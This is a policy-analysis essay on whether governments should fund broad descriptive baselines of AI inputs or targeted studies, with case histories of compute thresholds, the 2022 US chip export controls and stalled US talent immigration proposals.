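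Part of their advice goes against describing inputs with no decision in mind. They warned that a government could easily fund a measurement body that produced the wrong information and had little contact with the officials who needed its help. They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for officials with a clear need.

Their proposal also relied heavily on what AI researchers and companies made public, and they did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' intellectual property. This limitation mattered less in 2021 than it does now, when companies are so secretive about training compute. A government restricted to public sources would produce estimates much like Epoch AI's. Later proposals for Britain considered how the government could learn more. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) looked at monitoring by central government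 and individual regulators. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggests that frontier developers voluntarily report the compute requirements and capability tests of some new models, starting before release.

### What is a baseline worth?

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves a decision, so information that doesn't change the decision has no value, according to *Value-of-Information*, a set of notes on a Stanford University website.

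Suppose a government is considering a computing centre for universities. The centre would bring a benefit of 10 if academics are short of compute and a loss of 5 if they aren't. Officials think there is a 20 per cent chance of a shortage. Without more information, the expected value of building is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2, so they don't build. If they could learn for certain from a baseline whether there was a shortage, they would build only when there was one, and the expected value would be 0.2 × 10, or 2. If the finance ministry would block the centre regardless, the baseline would be worth nothing for this decision.

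A targeted study should help more with the decision it was written for. Say it is worth 10 to that decision, but the decision has only a 10 per cent chance of arising. Its expected value is 1. A baseline worth 2 to each of twelve such decisions has an expected value of

$$12 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 2.4$$

If the baseline loses half its value each year and the decisions come two years after it is published, the baseline is worth only 0.6. These numbers are invented, so how the result changes with them is more useful than the result itself.

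| Assumptions | Targeted study | Baseline, decisions now | Baseline, decisions in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The study's decision has a 30 per cent chance | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| The baseline helps with four decisions | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Officials overlook the baseline half the time | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| The baseline takes four years to lose half its value | 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

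With the original numbers, the baseline is worth less than the study after about 15 months, assuming the study doesn't age. If the study also lost half its value each year, it would be worth 0.25 after two years, and the baseline would always be worth 2.4 times as much. But a count of chips probably ages faster than, say, a study of what trade law allows.

The most important assumption is that nobody can tell which decision is coming. If analysts could identify a decision with more than a 24 per cent chance of arising, a targeted study would be worth more than even a fresh baseline. Sometimes they can. The Bureau of Industry and Security is still taking comments on its rule for rented chips, so a study of the right threshold has an obvious use. If the agency were certain to reconsider the threshold, and the study were worth 10 to that decision, the study would be worth about four times as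 much as the baseline.

The figure of twelve decisions also needs justifying, because a new baseline is worth 2 to a decision only if officials can't get the same facts elsewhere, and Epoch AI already publishes many of them. Even with twelve possible uses, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of the decisions arises, assuming they are independent, compared with a 90 per cent chance that the targeted study goes unused.

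Costs could reverse the ranking too. If the baseline costs three times as much as the study, it returns 0.8 times as much per unit of cost. But keeping the baseline current for two years would raise its value from 0.6 to 2.4, so updates are worthwhile if they cost less than 1.8 in total.

All these sums treat a small benefit to many decisions as equal to a large benefit to one, which makes sense for someone who is neutral about risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility, a standard measure, for such comparisons when attitudes to risk matter. A government that badly wants to avoid one particular disaster could reasonably pay for the targeted study even though it will probably never need the results.

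The example also leaves out records that nobody can create later. *The Closing Window* argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI development even if they don't want to do so now. Tracking new chips as they leave the few factories that make them looks much easier than finding chips that have already changed hands, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records. This is a good reason to start recording chip sales early. However, the argument starts from a particular decision that governments might face, so it supports targeted work as much as a general baseline.

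### Do baselines age too fast?

Some entries certainly go out of date. Last year's figure for the largest training run is probably several times too low, and market shares in high-bandwidth memory can shift noticeably within a quarter. Maas expected his own review to be out of date before long.

Facts about who can supply what often stay accurate for longer. For example, it would take decades to develop a rival to ASML's lithography machines. Suppose half of the baseline's value comes from facts that lose half their value in four years, and the other half from figures that lose half theirs in one. After two years the baseline would be worth about 1.15 instead of 0.6, slightly more than the targeted study.

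Old entries can become more useful over time. Sheehan and Zhuang could follow Chinese researchers' careers because MacroPolo had kept the researchers' names and recorded where they worked in 2019. MacroPolo didn't need to foresee that use. A baseline that publishes only totals loses much of this benefit.

### Measuring what is easy to count

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in public government documents. They found almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of their ten sources showed statistically significant signs. The method is standardised, so others can repeat it and compare results. But a government could write all its public documents without AI and still use AI heavily in its intelligence services, so it seems right to use the measure alongside others, as Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest.

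Data on inputs have the same weakness. Conference authors and final training runs are relatively easy to count, but both are poor guides to the research inside frontier developers. Stating the uncertainty helps, but people tend to repeat the number without it. It is better to occasionally measure an input accurately and check how far off the convenient measure is, as Denain and Wu did for research compute.

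Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, doubts that monitors can keep up at all, because regulated companies know more than the people who oversee them and AI developers are themselves still learning what their systems can do. This objection is stronger against monitoring capabilities than against monitoring inputs. A developer may not know what its next model will be able to do, but it knows how many chips it rents, so the government's problem is getting the company to disclose that number.

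### Is a description ever neutral?

Anyone writing a baseline has to choose what to include. Buchanan's triad of inputs, for example, leaves out the electricity a data centre takes from its neighbours. A table of chip shares can lead readers to think about a race if it compares the United States with China, or about monopoly if it divides the same chips among companies, even if both versions are accurate.

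Whittlestone and Clark argue that somebody will choose the measurements anyway, and that a government is more likely than a company to choose them in the public interest. That depends on which part of government chooses. A defence ministry and a competition authority would probably collect different figures, and neither would have much reason to count the people who label training data. Publishing the underlying records would let others regroup them, but it wouldn't supply data that nobody collected. Any choice of measurements therefore leaves something out, but targeted studies usually leave out even more because they collect only what their question requires.

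### Could a map of chokepoints make rivalry worse?

A list of suppliers that nobody can replace can help a regulator, but it can also help a government that wants to hurt a rival. The rival can use the same list to decide which substitutes to develop first. Even figures that reveal no weak points can increase competition. Two countries that learn they are almost level may each spend more, because a little extra effort could put either ahead.

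*Value-of-Information* states that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off. That holds for one person deciding alone, who can always ignore the information, but it can fail when others also see it and react. If one country restricts exports after reading a description of the inputs to AI and another retaliates, both may end up worse off than if nobody had written the description.

Keeping a description of the inputs secret isn't obviously safer. The United States and China already know many of each other's weak points and have used them, so a public list of well-known suppliers adds little. Secrecy also helped Groves mislead American decision-makers about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. And countries that wanted to limit AI development together would need to know roughly where the chips were before they could trust each other's promises. The case for withholding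 information is strongest for new and specific details, such as which small supplier has no spare capacity, rather than for market shares that investors can already look up.

### What if nobody uses it?

*AI policy and strategy research*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that several experts said much AI governance research may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was any good. The article also describes how CSET's early work on export controls was ready when American officials needed it, but we can't tell from one well-known success how much similar work had no effect.

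On Dafoe's model, writing a report may train a good adviser even if nobody reads it. But the same defence could be made of any failed project. If most of the value lies in expertise and networks, neglected reports are hardly evidence against the research, and its supporters need another way to find out if they are wrong. For instance, they could check whether former researchers go on to advise governments, and whether those advisers do better than people who learned the subject elsewhere.

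The written part is easier to test. Before collecting a figure, researchers could ask officials what they would do if it turned out high and what they would do if it turned out low. For example, researchers might ask an official who licenses chip exports about the number of H200s running in mainland China. If she would issue the same licences whether it was 10,000 or 600,000, the count doesn't help with that decision. The researchers should probably count something else if every other official they can find also gives the same answer for both numbers.

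## Did earlier descriptions of the inputs shape policy?

Some descriptions of the inputs to AI are now old enough to have had visible effects. Three worth tracing are OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the growth in training compute, CSET's studies of the chip supply chain from 2019 to 2021, and the data on AI researchers that preceded a set of American immigration proposals in 2021. Finding policies that came after each of them is easy, but showing that the description contributed is much harder. Citations, testimony, appointments and officials' own accounts are evidence of a link, but the order of events alone is very weak evidence.

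### From a doubling time to a legal threshold

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute behind well-known AI results since 2012, by counting operations where possible and otherwise working from the hardware used. OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two or three, and found that compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold. The original post, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later corrected to 3.4.

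OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive, and called for early work on safety and malicious use. It didn't propose a legal threshold. Dafoe cited the doubling time that August. He also thanked Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis, so the citation shows only that the estimate spread quickly among people who already knew each other.

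The compute trend that OpenAI had reported soon ended. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that such growth would become unaffordable, and a later CSET study also concluded that it couldn't last. By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading model of 2012, only twice the multiple that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, had reached in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown about 450-fold in those two and a half years.

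This mattered less than one might expect, because a threshold depends mainly on how much compute models have already used, while the growth rate determines how soon the threshold goes out of date. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required American companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model trained with that much compute.

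The order gave no source for these numbers and applied them provisionally, until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. The closest match in the research literature is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which offers 10²⁶ as an example of a threshold and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million. The paper makes no definite recommendation and describes none of the possible definitions as fully satisfying. It first came out in July 2023, but the revised text is from a week after the order, so the shared number doesn't show who influenced whom.

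The same pair of numbers appeared in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. This suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) describes 10²⁶ as an established standard, but it cites research papers for the general approach rather than any account by the people who drafted the rules.

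The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has capabilities matching the most advanced models, but it gives no source for that number. In December 2023 the Commission said the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published the training compute for these models, so officials must have had an outside estimate, a leak or private information. Epoch AI's estimates are an obvious candidate, but the Commission didn't name its source.

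The documented links to Epoch come later. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites Epoch for the claim that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's research centre also recruited outside experts, including Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, to study the threshold. The resulting study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), says only that the EU "likely" chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time. If specialists working for the Commission had to guess the reason, the public record probably contains little about how the decision was made.

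Data on training compute almost certainly made these thresholds possible, since nobody could have chosen a sensible number without knowing roughly how much compute existing models had used. There is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's growth rate influenced anyone who wrote the laws.

### Is a fixed number of operations a good test?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed number to identify dangerous models. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model after training or give it more compute when it answers. Thresholds also depend on regulators being able to predict which abilities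 appear at which scale.

Others have since made similar objections. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the AI Act's thresholds could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and say their recommendations would probably have differed if they had written a year earlier. They also point out that any definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to find methods that fall just outside it.

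Supporters of the thresholds disagree about whether to lower or raise them over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests lowering a threshold as algorithms improve, so that it continues to cover equally capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects it to rise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 10²⁶ in October 2023. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the first approach would have lowered it to 3.7 × 10²⁴ by October 2026. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year, the second would have raised it to 1.25 × 10²⁸, which is 25 times the largest run Epoch lists and would cover no known model.

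Erben and colleagues favour the second aim, using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and have it reviewed twice a year. They also suggest setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which avoids relying on a forecast. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so that rule would give a threshold of about 5 × 10²⁵, half the fixed number they recommend.

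Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) supports using them to select models for reporting and evaluation, while accepting that capability sometimes jumps unexpectedly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers them most useful as an initial metric. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider may be able to check the figure without seeing the model. Capability tests are more relevant to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

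This answers much of Hooker's criticism of the American order, which mostly required companies to report information. It is less convincing for the AI Act, which also requires developers of models above the threshold to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. But the Act lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, and lets the Commission designate risky models below the threshold. The power to designate models answers the objection about small models only if the Commission notices them in time.

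California is the clearest case of expert advice influencing the form of a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and then asked a group of experts for a report. Their draft considered thresholds based on compute and on features of the developer. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, agreed with the experts that compute was preferable for the time being, combined with other measures. It also warned that any threshold would become obsolete and so should be easy to update.

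State senator Scott Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to follow the experts' report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law kept 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue test.

Revenue is easier to check than FLOP because it appears in a company's accounts, and a test based on it spares small companies and universities. But it measures whether a developer can afford compliance rather than how dangerous its model is. DeepSeek released V3 when its revenue was probably far below $500 million. A state that adds a revenue test to a compute test therefore accepts missing some capable models to lighten the burden on small developers.

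### Chip studies and the October 2022 rules

The evidence of influence is much better for chips, and most of it concerns people. In December 2019, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or less. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, and Khan, a researcher at CSET, raised the possibility of coordinated export controls. The following April, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced chip factories if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it the equipment.

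CSET published its more descriptive studies after it had recommended controls. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) set out the existing controls. In January 2021 Khan published *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a survey of every part of the chain, and put his recommendations in a separate brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). This is a poor example of description coming before any thought of a decision, although the survey could also help someone with a different policy in mind. Khan's co-author, Carrick Flynn, had argued in 2017 that most concrete policy work should wait.

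Khan told China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage* that policymakers need a deep understanding of the supply chain to design precise controls that do little unintended harm. He got the chance to apply this himself when he joined the Biden White House in 2021. Ben Buchanan, who had written about the AI triad for CSET, joined that year too. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became a technology and national security adviser to the president, though he left a few months before the rules came out. 80,000 Hours says that CSET researchers also testified to Congress about how useful hardware controls might be. 80,000 Hours shares a major funder with CSET, but the testimony and appointments are on the public record.

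Buchanan gives an insider's account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He names Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as members of a small group that entered government in 2021 already convinced that computing power mattered. Several of them had written about it in 2019 and 2020, and he says the theory "was worked out long before". The rest of the government did not agree until 2022. Buchanan has an interest in saying that he and his colleagues were right early, but his account matches the dates of their publications.

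Research on compute trends also contributed here, in a way that OpenAI's 2018 post hadn't suggested. Buchanan says his group's conviction came from a 2020 paper on scaling laws, by Amodei and others, and from the release of GPT-3 that year. Scaling laws relate compute to a model's performance, which the post's doubling time didn't do.

The October 2022 rules barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most useful for AI and restricted equipment and software for making advanced chips. The equipment controls resemble Khan's proposals. The chip ban matches those proposals less closely, because Khan and Flynn wanted China to remain dependent on chips from democracies, which requires China to keep buying them. The ban is closer to Buchanan's 2020 argument that America should concentrate on computing power.

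The controls on machines also left a gap that Khan's research had covered. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have been buying older deep ultraviolet immersion machines and adapting them to make more advanced chips. ASML makes all the EUV machines, so Khan must have meant older equipment when including Japanese suppliers in 2019. The government knew enough to act against these machines in 2022. Buchanan says the aggressive option was to ban the equipment worldwide under the foreign direct product rule instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

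Some of the controls came about without CSET. The Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse in mid-2019, under pressure from the Trump administration and months before Khan's first study. The US government also restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Officials were already interested in the subject, which may be why they hired people who had studied it. CSET's work probably made the 2022 rules earlier, more detailed and more focused on AI, rather than changing the direction of policy.

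### The immigration proposals that Congress dropped

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. The commission's 2021 report included proposals on chips and talent. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) recommended judicious, targeted export controls. It also recommended that the Dutch and Japanese governments join the United States in refusing licences for advanced lithography machines, including immersion machines.

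On talent, the commission proposed raising the number of employment-based green cards, which give permanent residence, from 140,000 to 280,000 a year. Foreigners who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university would receive one automatically. The commission also wanted new visas for entrepreneurs and for researchers in emerging technologies, and broader use of the existing O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability.

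Good data were available by then. Well over half the researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample worked in the United States, but only about 20 per cent had an American first degree. CSET had found in 2019 that most foreigners who completed AI-related doctorates in America stayed afterwards. Together, these findings showed that the United States relied heavily on foreign researchers and usually kept them.

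The data described the existing supply of researchers well, but they didn't show how many more would come or stay if the government issued more green cards, and the proposals depended on that estimate. A legislator could even read the high stay rates as a reason to leave the law alone.

The main proposal came close to passing. In February 2022 the House of Representatives approved a bill that would have exempted foreigners with science and engineering doctorates from the annual limits on green cards. The Senate's version had no such exemption, and negotiators left it out of the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed that August. The law did provide about $50 billion for American chip manufacturing. Congress had heard the national security case for both measures, but the exemption would have reopened its long dispute over immigration.

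The administration did make smaller changes that needed no vote. In January 2022 it clarified how scientists and engineers could qualify for O-1 visas and added 22 fields to a programme that lets foreign science graduates work in the country for up to three years. The 2023 executive order told agencies to make it easier for AI experts to come. These steps followed NSCAI's report and resemble some of its minor recommendations, but that does not show that the report influenced them. They did not increase the supply of green cards, and later policy moved in the other direction, with a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas from September 2025.

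### Data, levers and people

The table sets the three cases side by side, with the evidence of influence separate from the result.

| | Training compute | Chip supply | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the description | Useful levels; a growth rate that soon failed | Detailed, covering every stage | Good counts; little on how people respond to policy |
| Best evidence of influence | Later citations and expert appointments in the EU | Researchers in office; Buchanan's account | An official commission's recommendations |
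| Who had to act | The US president; European and Californian legislators | The US government, with Dutch and Japanese help for some machines | Congress, for more green cards |
| Main result | Thresholds in law | Export rules in 2022 | No increase in green cards |

Policymakers were not reliably more likely to use better data. OpenAI's doubling time was a poor guide to the following years, yet related work on compute ended up in law. MacroPolo's talent counts were sound, but the largest proposals still failed. Officials seem to need data good enough to make a rule workable. Accuracy beyond that point seems to have less effect on whether they act, though it can still affect whether the rule works.

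The talent case also suggests that appointments are not enough. Matheny was a member of NSCAI when it made its immigration proposals and then worked in the White House while Congress was considering the main one. He had at least as much access on talent as on chips, but he and his colleagues could not change the green-card limits without Congress.

The best explanation therefore seems to be the existence of a policy tool, particularly one that a single part of government can use alone. The administration could restrict chip exports under existing law and require reports on AI models by executive order. Immigration law is less flexible, because a president can block arrivals or impose conditions fairly easily but needs Congress to raise the limits. The European case is a partial exception because legislators had to agree, but they were already negotiating a large AI law and could add a number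 to it.

Three cases are too few to show whether descriptions shape policy, especially when all three are well known and come from America or Europe. The chip controls had a willing administration, a few suppliers and a perceived rival, and all of these may have mattered. Many lobbyists opposed the controls, but no large group of voters felt strongly about them, the way many do about immigration. A better test would start with a list of descriptive studies from around 2020, including forgotten ones, and check how many had any effect on policy.

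Buchanan recalls Matheny asking whether the government could find ten more opportunities like the chip controls. They later did something similar with biological equipment, but Buchanan knows of nothing else with as much leverage as the chip controls. If he is right, CSET's record on chips is weak evidence of what a typical study of inputs can achieve.

### Did the policies work?

The American reporting rule had little time to work. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and few developers would have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by then. In Europe, developers' duties began in August 2025. The European Commission was still using the 10²⁵ threshold in April 2026, despite the advice to raise it. A threshold can be easy to apply without improving safety, so the test is whether evaluations of the models above it led developers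 to change anything.

The chip controls have a longer and more mixed record. The American Enterprise Institute credits them with keeping EUV machines out of China and says Huawei's production is still a fraction of what American-led suppliers make. But until October 2023 the rules let Nvidia keep selling China slightly weaker chips, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security considered these chips nearly as good as the banned ones for training AI models.

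Buchanan now says he would have used the chip measure in the 2023 rules from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner. Khan expected a good description of the supply chain to prevent mistakes of detail like these. But his studies concentrated on who could make chips, and a rule on AI chips also has to anticipate how a designer will change a product to stay just below the limit. Nvidia's engineers knew more about that than any researcher working from public sources.

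Nobody can say whether more green cards would have worked, because the United States didn't try issuing more. The recent fall in arrivals makes the idea look more attractive than it did in 2021. But many of the Chinese researchers who now stay in China have good jobs there, and some might have turned down an American green card.
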